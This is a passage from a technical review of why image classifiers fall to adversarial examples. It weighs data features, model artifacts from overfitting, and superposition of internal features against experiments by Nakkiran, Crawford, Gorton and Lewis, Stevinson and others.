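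If that account is right for even some attacks, a perturbation that looks like static may act on internal features with a recognizable meaning, such as a detector for dog noses.

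## When are adversarial examples artifacts of one trained model?

The relabeling experiment showed that PGD's perturbations contain patterns that predict the label, but not that an attack needs such patterns. A trained network may also have artifacts, which are weaknesses that reflect no pattern in the data and that another network trained on the same pictures would lack. Participants in the 2019 debate called these "bugs". *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that an attacker who looks for artifacts can find one for almost any picture.

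### An attack that fools only one network

Suppose an attacker wants a network $f$ to label a dog "plane". PGD follows the gradient toward "plane", and part of that gradient may point toward things that real pictures of planes have in common, such as a blue background. Nakkiran tried to remove that part. He trained ten more networks $f_i$ on CIFAR-10, with the same architecture as $f$ but different random starting weights, and looked for a changed image $x'$ that minimizes

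$$L(f, x', t) + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

The first term falls as the output of $f$ moves toward the target label $t$. The second is low only if the other ten networks still give the correct label $y$. A change that makes the picture more plane-like for every network lowers the first term but raises the second, so keeping both terms low requires a change that works on $f$ alone.

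Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained network that he had not used in the attack. He also repeated the fixed-target version of the relabeling experiment, in which every altered image gets the label of the next class.

| Attack and size limit | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Trained on the images: accuracy on true labels | Trained on the images: accuracy on shifted labels |
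|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack fools its target about as often as PGD does, but it almost never transfers, and a network trained on its adversarial examples learns nothing useful from the perturbations. That network scores below the 10% expected from guessing because it learns to attach the wrong labels to the visible shapes.

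The 2.5% score may make these perturbations seem to contain slightly less of the target class than they do. The second term also rewards changes that make the ten networks more confident of the correct class, so the attack may add faint dog patterns to a dog that the new training set labels "frog". Random targets avoid this because the correct class is unrelated to the new label. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with random targets, the new network scored 11.3%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD examples. If the perturbations had contained many features of the target class, robust or fragile, the score should have been well above 10%.

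Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result, since they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added Nakkiran's images to their plot comparing how well networks learn from perturbations with how often the attacks transfer. The new point fell on the trend line, which they took as further evidence that transfer and useful features are linked. A footnote in a later version of the original paper cites Nakkiran's examples as an exception.

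The reply is weaker where Engstrom and colleagues note that networks trained on their fixed-target set learned the fragile patterns better than the misleading visible shapes. Networks trained on Nakkiran's PGD examples also learned the fragile patterns better under the Euclidean limit (33.2% to 27.3%), but they learned the shapes better under the limit of 8/255 per pixel value (40.4% to 23.7%). Which of the two networks learn better therefore depends on the attack.

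### How overfitting can create artifacts

Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data have no fragile pattern for a network to learn. Each picture is a white or a black square of the same size as a CIFAR-10 image, with pixel values near $+1$ or $-1$:

$$x = s\,(y\mathbf{1} + u).$$

Here $y = \pm 1$ is the label, $\mathbf{1}$ is an all-white picture, and $u$ adds random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel value. The factor $s$ is $-1$ for 10% of the pictures, which reverses their color and makes their labels wrong. A classifier that averages the brightness can tell white from black even if an attacker changes every pixel value by up to 0.9.

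Nakkiran trained an ordinary image network on 10,000 of these squares until it fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel value was then enough to flip its answer on almost all test pictures. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The vulnerability appears only when the data has both label noise and pixel noise. Without pixel noise, a mislabeled white square would be identical to a correctly labeled one, and no network could fit both. Pixel noise makes the two squares slightly different, so the network can fit both, but only if its output changes steeply between nearly identical pictures.

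Even this problem has non-robust features under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, which counts any function of the input as a feature. One such function equals the brightness on every square in the data and behaves erratically everywhere else. Nakkiran considered the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. His claim that the squares have no non-robust features relies on an informal idea of what counts as a property of the data, but it's hard to see what fragile pattern anyone could find in them.

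In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues found a similar effect with handwritten digits. They took one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, made thousands of noisy copies, flipped some of the labels and trained a network until it fit them all. The adversarial examples clustered around the mislabeled training images in the network's last-layer activations. An attack on a 0 tended to move it toward another 0 that the network had memorized as a 1. Far fewer attacks worked early in training, when the network had learned the digits but not yet the wrong labels.

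Standard datasets also contain wrong labels, and Sanyal and colleagues found some in both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Normally trained networks had fit these wrong labels, but adversarially trained networks had not. In a separate test, they gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. A normally trained network fit every label, while an adversarially trained one disagreed with the assigned labels on 997 training images, 994 of them from the randomized group.

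How much of the vulnerability of real image classifiers comes from memorized labels is less clear. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved that with enough data, any classifier that fits randomly flipped labels must be vulnerable on at least a quarter of inputs. The number of training examples $m$ has to satisfy

$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

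where $\eta$ is the share of flipped labels, $1-\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee holds, and $N$ is the number of balls, each with a radius of half the attacker's limit, that it takes to cover all possible inputs. If the inputs can be any image of MNIST's size and the limit is 0.2, this requires about $10^{784}$ training images. Experiments show the effect with 50,000.

Paleka and Sanyal also proved that the guarantee can't be much improved without assumptions about the data or the way networks learn, so the theorem leaves the practical effect largely unexplained. In their experiments, human labeling mistakes did less harm than random errors at the same rate. Sanyal and colleagues add that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. Memorized wrong labels can therefore cause artifacts, but they are probably not the main reason that networks misclassify slightly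 altered photographs. Nakkiran didn't test whether they cause the artifacts he found in CIFAR-10 networks.

### Measuring the mix

To test whether attacks in practice use data features, artifacts, or both, Crawford and colleagues showed each adversarial example to an ensemble of four other networks. These networks have the same architecture and training procedure as the attacked network and differ only in their random starting point. The ensemble's output should change if the perturbation alters a pattern that such networks generally learn from the data, and stay about the same if it exploits an artifact.

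Their score is

$$JS_{\Delta} = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src}),\, \tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}}.$$

The function $\tilde f$ gives the ensemble's average class probabilities, $x_{src}$ is the original image and $x_{adv}$ is the attacked one. $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for two identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. The denominator is the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes. If an attack makes a model classify a dog as a cat, a score of 1 means the ensemble's output changed as much as it normally differs between a real dog and a real cat, and a score near 0 means it hardly changed.

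Crawford and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps of PGD, targeting a specific wrong label each time, and scored only the successful attacks. The table gives the results for standard training and for sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which is described below.

| Limit per pixel value | Standard: accuracy under attack | Standard: successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | SAM: accuracy under attack | SAM: successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
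|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

On a standard network, most successful attacks at a perturbation limit of 1/255 look like artifacts, although only about a third of attacks succeed at that limit. At 8/255, the usual limit in this research, almost none of the successful attacks look like artifacts. On a set of house-number photographs, the share also fell as the limit rose, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the drop came at larger limits, with 36.6% of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255.

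The 0.2% score does not show that artifacts are rare at 8/255, because it describes what PGD tends to find. An attacker with that limit can still make every change that was possible at 1/255, and Nakkiran's attack found non-transferring examples for 98.6% of images at 8/255 on the same dataset. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive patterns shape the loss throughout training, so an attack that follows the gradient tends to change those patterns once the limit is large enough.

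Crawford and colleagues tested the artifact interpretation with data augmentation, the random flips, crops, slight rotations and color changes they had applied to the pictures during training. Such training encourages a network to use features that survive these alterations, so an attack that uses those features should survive them too, while an artifact might not. They made ordinary PGD examples and non-transferring examples at a limit of 16/255, then applied the same alterations to both. The ordinary examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. The non-transferring ones kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

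This supports a real difference between the two kinds of attack, but only at the extremes. Nakkiran's method has to find a change that fools one network but not several others, and a change that finely balanced might stop working under a slight crop whatever its cause. The test also doesn't cover the low-scoring attacks that PGD finds by itself at 1/255, which are the ones that matter for the measured mix. It doesn't suggest a defense either, because the attacker didn't try to find changes that survive augmentation.

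### What sharpness-aware minimization removes

Crawford and colleagues changed the pixels of individual adversarial examples in random directions and plotted how the loss changed. Around a low-scoring example, the loss for the wrong label had a narrow minimum, so a slight random change could undo the attack. The loss was much flatter around a high-scoring example, about as flat as around an ordinary photograph. This led them to a training method that aims for a different kind of flatness.

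Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(w+\epsilon, x, y)\right].$$

Sharpness-aware minimization has the same form of objective as adversarial training, but the worst-case change $\epsilon$ applies to the weights $w$ instead of the image. It was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that it also raised accuracy under a small attack from 3.4% to 25.4%, and accuracy on clean images from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training reached 52.4% to 57.5% under attack, but its clean accuracy fell to 64.2% or lower.

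Zhang and colleagues attributed the gain to more robust features. A layer with weights $W$ turns its input $x$ into $Wx$. Changing the input by $\delta$ shifts the result by $W\delta$, and changing the weights by $\Delta$ shifts it by $\Delta x$, so later layers that learn to tolerate one shift may also tolerate the other. Zhang and colleagues also analyzed a linear classifier with one robust feature and many fragile ones, each averaging $+\eta$ in one class and $-\eta$ in the other. When perturbations are limited to size $\epsilon$, adversarial training multiplies the relative weight on the robust feature by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$, and sharpness-aware minimization multiplies it by about $1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2$. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, these factors are 2 and 1.0017. In this example, sharpness-aware minimization does shift weight toward the robust feature, but far too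 little to account for a gain of 22 percentage points.

Crawford and colleagues tested the explanation directly by measuring the smallest change that would fool a network when the attacker could use gradients only from the ensemble, so that the change had to act on something the networks share. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the average smallest change was 0.013 for both standard training and sharpness-aware minimization, and 0.051 for adversarial training. Sharpness-aware minimization thus left the shared features as fragile as standard training did, while adversarial training made the change needed to flip them about four times as large.

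The share of artifacts did fall. At a limit of 1/255, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and the share scoring below 0.01 fell from 23.1% to 0.5%. The gain in accuracy under attack also appears mainly at the smallest limits and is gone by 5/255, which fits a method that removes artifacts but leaves fragile features in place. This may also explain the gain that Zhang and colleagues measured. Their attack had a Euclidean length of at most about 0.125, whereas Crawford and colleagues needed 0.38 on average to flip shared features, though in different networks.

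It's less certain that flatness is the reason. The minima around low-scoring examples are narrow with respect to changes in pixels, while sharpness-aware minimization seeks minima that are flat with respect to changes in weights. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that networks trained with this method, or with other common forms of regularization, often end up in *sharper* minima, sometimes with better robustness. The comparison of scores may also be flawed, because Crawford and colleagues trained the ensemble with the same method as the attacked network. If sharpness-aware minimization makes separately trained networks more alike, attacks will transfer more often and score higher for that reason alone. The gain in accuracy at 1/255 doesn't depend on the ensemble, so at least some protection against small attacks is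 real.

### The gap on the "robust" dataset

Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter fragile patterns out of the training images. Ordinary training on the filtered images produced a fairly robust network, but in their own tests it was much less robust than the network that did the filtering. With changes of Euclidean length 0.5, its accuracy was 21.85%, compared with 70.90% for the filtering network. The gap is wider under harder attacks. Crawford and colleagues found that when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255, a network trained on the filtered images kept 2.0% accuracy, while an adversarially trained one kept 61.6%.

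Li and colleagues had seen the gap using AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that needs little tuning. With perturbations limited to 4/255, their network trained on filtered images had 12.4% accuracy under attack. With a Euclidean limit of 0.5, augmenting the data with flips, crops and color changes raised accuracy from 8.2% to 20.8%. When they trained on filtered images with contrastive learning, accuracy at 4/255 was just 0.23%.

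They inferred that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability. If the filtered images contain only robust features and networks trained on them are still fragile, the remaining weakness must lie in the models, and a defense would have to address both the data and the models. On this reading, the adversarial examples that still fool these networks would be artifacts of the models.

Crawford and colleagues expected the same result, but the network trained on filtered images seemed to have learned fragile features again. When they attacked it at 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, and most had changed patterns that the ensemble also used. As a check, they used this network as the filter for a second dataset. An adversarially trained filter produces images that visibly resemble their labels, but this one produced images that mostly looked like their unrelated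 starting pictures, as happens with a standard network.

Their explanation builds on Springer and colleagues' idea that robust features contain fragile ones. If a network recognizes a dog by a combination of many small patterns, an image that matches the whole combination will contain the small patterns too. Ordinary training on that image can produce a network that uses a few of them and ignores the rest. The dataset alone doesn't determine which features a network will use, because that also depends on how the network processes the images.

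This means the gap is no longer evidence for artifacts, but it doesn't show that Li and colleagues were wrong about models. At 5/255, 30.9% of the successful attacks on the network trained on filtered images scored below 0.10, about twice the share for a standard network. The explanation also supports their broader point, because it implies that the training method partly determines which patterns become weaknesses.

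The gap also weakens Engstrom and colleagues' argument, based on the filtered dataset, that the standard parts of training do not cause adversarial examples, because ordinary training on that dataset does not give a robust network at 8/255. Nakkiran's squares support their argument better. As they noted, standard networks stay robust on the squares if there is no label noise or overfitting.

### Does transfer show that an attack used the data?

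Crawford and colleagues' conclusions depend on the assumption that an attack affects the ensemble if and only if it changes data features. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail for some architectures and datasets, particularly where separate training runs give very different results. They also acknowledge that artifacts and data features probably lie on a continuum.

Some evidence for the assumption is that a change computed only from the data, without using any network, can fool different kinds of model. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues (2017) took handwritten 3s and 7s and shifted each digit toward the average of the other class. The digits stayed easy to read, though some pictures showed a faint trace of the other digit. The shift reduced a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, and that of a convolutional network, the usual kind for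 images, from 99.9% to 76%.

The same researchers also built a case where an attack uses a perfectly predictive pattern but doesn't transfer. They changed two center pixels in every picture so that the two values had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear model cannot use this rule, because neither pixel is informative alone. A quadratic model, which can multiply the two values, learned to rely on it. Before the change, attacks transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, an attack on the two pixels fooled only the quadratic model, and the usual attack fooled only the linear one.

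Crawford and colleagues reduce this risk by giving all the networks the same architecture and training, but the score then depends on which networks are in the ensemble. Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between supervised and contrastive networks, so the same perturbation might score high with an ensemble of one kind and low with an ensemble of the other. A low score shows that similar networks don't respond to a change, but the data may still contain a corresponding pattern.

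Another problem is that an attack's size affects whether it fools a second network. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far an image must move in an adversarial direction to reach the decision boundary, where a network's label changes. The average distance to the first network's boundary was 1.64, and the second network's boundary lay about 0.32 away from the first. An attack of length 1.8 would typically fool only the first network, while one of length 5 with the same pattern would fool both. This could explain part of the fall from 64.3% to 0.2%. At 1/255, an attack may change a real data feature just enough to push one network over its boundary while the ensemble's output barely moves. The score is graded, which should reduce the problem, but Crawford and colleagues don't separate the size of a change from its kind.

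High scores can also be misleading. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) lists similar decision boundaries and shared data features as separate explanations of transfer, and boundaries can be similar for reasons other than useful patterns. All the networks in the ensemble train on the same pictures, including the mislabeled ones. If they all memorize the same cat picture as a "dog", an attack that moves other cat pictures toward it could fool all of them. The attack would then be scored as using a data feature, although it exploits the kind of overfitting that Nakkiran meant by a bug.

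Training each network on different photographs would help show whether attacks transfer because the networks memorized the same mistakes, since each network would then memorize different ones. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that attacks sometimes transfer between networks trained on separate images, so shared mistakes cannot explain all transfer. Training on separate images would still not rule out weaknesses that networks share because their internal features overlap in similar ways.

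## Do overlapping internal features create the weakness?

The third explanation of adversarial examples is that internal features overlap. A layer that stores more features than it has dimensions can't keep them all separate, so raising one feature changes the readings of others slightly. This overlap offers a possible reason why training would produce weights that respond to so many tiny changes, which Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic doesn't explain.

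### Storing more features than dimensions

A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. In superposition, a network uses those extra directions to store extra features. The cost appears when a later layer reads a feature. If the activations are a sum $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$ of directions of length one, the reading of feature $j$ is

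$$v_j^{\top}h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i).$$

The term $a_j$ is the feature's own activation. The rest is interference from the other active features, each of which contributes its activation multiplied by its overlap with feature $j$. The overlap is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed when training accepts this cost. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and rebuild it:

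$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were active less often. When the features were active all the time, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

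Overlap causes little error for rare features because they seldom occur together. If two features are each active on 1% of inputs, independently, both are active on only one input in 10,000. The ReLU also sets negative readings to zero, and a negative bias $b$ can cancel small positive ones.

The benefits of overlapping features depend on the inputs being ordinary. An attacker can change many features slightly at once, each in whichever direction helps the attack. Suppose 50 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with a target feature. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the target's reading, but raising all 50 by 0.1 adds 0.5, which may be far more than the bias can cancel.

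Some overlap is unavoidable in common networks. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096. The directions for those classes or tokens therefore can't all be at right angles to each other. This doesn't establish whether attacks succeed because of the overlap.

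### Five features in two dimensions

In the pentagon arrangement, five features are spaced at 72-degree intervals in a plane, and the network chooses the class whose feature has the highest reading. If feature 1 is active at strength 1 and the others are at zero, the readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its neighbors (features 2 and 5), and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. The network correctly chooses class 1.

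An attacker wants class 2 instead, using a change of the smallest possible Euclidean length. Stevinson and colleagues proved that in a linear network the best change is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_2 - w_1),$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that carries the inputs into the bottleneck and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. In the pentagon, the same direction stores and reads each feature. Each input should therefore change in proportion to its feature's overlap with feature 2 minus its overlap with feature 1, which gives −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12.

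| Feature | Overlap with feature 1 | Overlap with feature 2 | Change needed to reach the boundary | Input after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.14 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.00 | +0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | +0.22 | 0.22 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

Features 3 and 5 change most and together account for 72% of the shift in the gap between classes 1 and 2, although neither is evidence for either class. A total change of length 0.37 brings the readings for the two classes to a tie at 0.65. Any further change in that direction flips the answer, even though feature 1 is still by far the largest true input.

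With five dimensions and all the features at right angles, only inputs 1 and 2 would matter. The attacker would need a change of length 0.71, which would bring both inputs to 0.5. The network would switch to class 2 just as class 2 became the right answer, so the change would not be an adversarial example.

In the table, input 5 can go negative, which many kinds of data don't allow. If no input can fall below zero, the attacker must rely on the other features and needs a change of length 0.47. Feature 1 is then still at 0.78, well above feature 3 at 0.35.

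Large overlaps are not essential either. For $n$ features spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the same calculation gives a length of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{2n}\,(1-c)},$$

where $c$ is the overlap between the two classes in question. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, a typical overlap is only about 0.2. Even if the two classes are exactly at right angles ($c = 0$), the required length falls from 0.71 to 0.32, because the attacker can use small overlaps with all the others.

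### Changing overlap and robustness in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested the link in their toy networks. They made features rarer, which led the networks to store more of them, and attacked each network by changing its input by up to 10% of the average input's length. Gradient descent worked poorly for finding attacks because rare features leave most ReLUs at zero, where the gradient is also zero, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features stored per dimension.

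Elhage and colleagues note that even with unlimited data, the best solution for rare features may be to overlap them, leaving the network open to attack. This effect does not come from overfitting, unlike the weakness in Nakkiran's black and white squares. However, Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment to test both whether changing superposition affects vulnerability and whether training against attacks affects superposition. Their networks had 100 features and 20 dimensions. They first varied how rare the features were, as Elhage and colleagues had, but used a more conventional attack that adds a little noise and then takes one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition. They then trained the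 networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same level of rarity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were harder to attack than ordinarily trained ones. In the pair they examined most closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

Changing the rarity of features also changes the data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data should work against their result, because an input with fewer active features leaves fewer active ReLUs for an attack to pass through. Adversarial training avoids the problem by keeping the data the same, but it could lower both overlap and vulnerability without one causing the other.

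The number of features doesn't fully explain vulnerability, even in these models. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, although the networks were storing more features than they had dimensions. This is probably because features in an opposite pair interfere only negatively, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Robust networks were also often harder to attack than their level of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of the same number of features are safer than others.

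### Predicting attacks from the arrangement

Stevinson and colleagues tested the role of the arrangement of features directly, using a task where they could recompute the right answer after every attack. Each input contains one or more numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. The network must pass these numbers through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than classes. An attack counts only if it changes the network's answer without changing which class has the largest sum.

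PGD found changes that pointed in almost exactly the direction the formula predicted. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and random directions average 0, the similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Adding a ReLU to the output did not change the last two figures.

We should expect this match whether or not features overlap. In any linear network, the best way to close the gap between two classes is to follow the weights, and a competent gradient attack should find that direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly argues that the formula alone does not establish that superposition is the source of the vulnerability. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Stevinson and colleagues changed the overlap.

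When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the networks learned directions at right angles to each other. None of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded, because every change that flipped the answer also changed which class was correct. But a wider bottleneck also gives the network more capacity, so another comparison varied the number of classes at two fixed widths. The table gives accuracy under attack.

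| Width of bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Crowding seems to matter more than the number of classes, though more classes could also make the task harder. In the table, accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

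The formula also captures differences between networks that counting their features and dimensions would miss. For example, two networks might each store three classes in two dimensions, with classes 1 and 2 at right angles. In one network, class 3 lies halfway between them, so it overlaps equally with both, and an attack from class 1 to class 2 gains nothing by changing class 3's input. In the other, class 3 lies halfway between class 1 and the opposite of class 2, and lowering class 3's input is the most efficient single change an attacker can make.

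### When networks share an arrangement

Rotating all of a network's features together doesn't change how much they overlap, so two networks whose feature arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. This may explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained from different random starting points should share attacks to the extent that training on the data gives their features the same arrangement.

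Stevinson and colleagues varied that push by changing which inputs tended to be active together. When inputs were independent, training could arrange the classes in many ways, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When inputs came in pairs, 33% transferred. When every class tended to be active alongside its neighbors in a fixed circular order, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. For six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' overlaps rose from 0.18 to 0.47 to 0.92 across the three conditions.

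This result counts as prediction, the most demanding grade of diagnosis, because the overlap between features indicates which networks will share attacks. It comes from small networks trained on artificial data, where the features are known in advance. In image classifiers, the same researchers found that overlaps between class directions were similar from one training run to the next, with cats closer to dogs, for example. Their explanation of transfer requires this similarity, but the finding isn't a measurement of transfer.

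The similarity also depended on the network's accuracy. Networks pretrained on millions of other images came close to 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and their ten classes were about equally far apart, in an order that varied from run to run. If similar overlaps in the last layer make attacks transfer, attacks should transfer less well between networks of this kind, unless earlier layers also share an arrangement.

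### Bottlenecks in image classifiers

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, with a narrow bottleneck just before the class outputs. For each successful attack, they estimated how far the pixel changes pushed each class's score. They then compared these effects with how much each class's direction overlapped with the line from the source class to the target class. They excluded the source and target classes because any successful attack must move those two scores in a known direction. In one example, an attack that changed the model's label from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", in line with the overlaps.

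The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 and for a repeat on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The accuracy under attack is for vision transformers when each pixel value can change by up to 2/255.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ResNet-50: correlation | ResNet-50: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 58.7% | 11.5% | 0.80 | 94.5% |
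| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 79.0% | 12.9% | 0.69 | 96.6% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.4% | 13.4% | 0.46 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.3% | 13.8% | 0.33 | 97.2% |

The correlation falls as the bottleneck widens, as the theory predicts. Damage to the vision transformer could also explain this trend, since the model gets only 58.7% of clean images right at the tightest bottleneck, compared with 89.3% at the widest. But this is probably not the main reason, because ResNet-50 loses less than three percentage points of accuracy and its correlation still falls from 0.80 to 0.33.

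However, part of the trend follows from the geometry of the test. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, two numbers determine all ten class scores, so any change that moves the image toward the target class must also move the other eight scores in a related way, whatever the attack is exploiting. Even random directions are more closely aligned in two dimensions than in ten, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.64 compared with 0.26. The same high correlation is therefore weaker evidence in two dimensions than in ten.

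Accuracy under attack is a more serious problem for the theory. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap by four-fifths, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1% in the runs that measured it, so the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack fell slightly, from about 20% to 15%. Because accuracy on blurred or noisy images did depend on width, Stevinson and colleagues cite the flat accuracy under attack as evidence that attacks don't succeed merely because a narrow network has less capacity. But if overlap between class directions were the main cause, reducing it this much should have helped.

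Overlap in earlier layers might explain why it didn't, because widening the last bottleneck doesn't stop those layers from storing features as before. Gorton and Lewis describe how an attack could build up this way, with interference in each layer passing false features to the next. Stevinson and colleagues' main test doesn't cover those layers. It uses the class directions because researchers can read them directly from the weights without searching for features.

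The effect can appear without a built-in bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained ordinary vision transformers with increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. As the penalty grew, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The overlaps were therefore a poor predictor of the attacks under the mildest penalty. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. They suggest that it may be the main cause where capacity is tight and a secondary one elsewhere.

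### Does adversarial training reduce superposition in real networks?

If overlap causes vulnerability, networks that have become robust should have less overlap. Elhage and colleagues made this prediction in 2022, but it is hard to test because nobody has a full list of a real network's features. Researchers have to rely on indirect measures that use sparse autoencoders, and the two main attempts have produced conflicting evidence.

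Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at several attack strengths. They trained SAEs on each network's activations and compared how accurately the SAEs could rebuild them with a fixed number of active features. The error was smaller for more robust networks. They reason that more superposition means more features to model and more interference between them, so a lower error suggests less superposition. They could not think of another change that would lower the error, but one possibility is that robust networks discard fine detail and concentrate their activity in fewer dimensions. This would make activations easier to rebuild even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

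They also counted the SAE features active on 100,000 clean and 100,000 attacked images. In the last block of layers, the average rose from 126 to 351 under PGD. It changed much less in earlier blocks, for example from 73 to 101 in the second-to-last. This fits the idea that an attack activates many overlapping features, but it is the weakest grade of evidence. A one-step gradient attack left the average in the last block almost unchanged, at 128. And because the SAEs weren't trained on attacked images, they may need many features to describe any activations that ordinary pictures don't produce.

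Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured something else, the number of features a layer effectively uses. They add up each SAE feature's activation over many inputs, convert the totals to shares $p_i$, and calculate

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}.$$

Four features with equal shares of the activity give $F = 4$. If one feature has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy networks, where this measure could be checked against the weights, it had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

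Adversarial training raised the number of effective features to as much as twice the original on two-class tasks, but reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Small networks tended to lose features, and large ones tended to gain them. In a full-width ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity may become robust by adding features, whereas one without spare capacity has to prune them.

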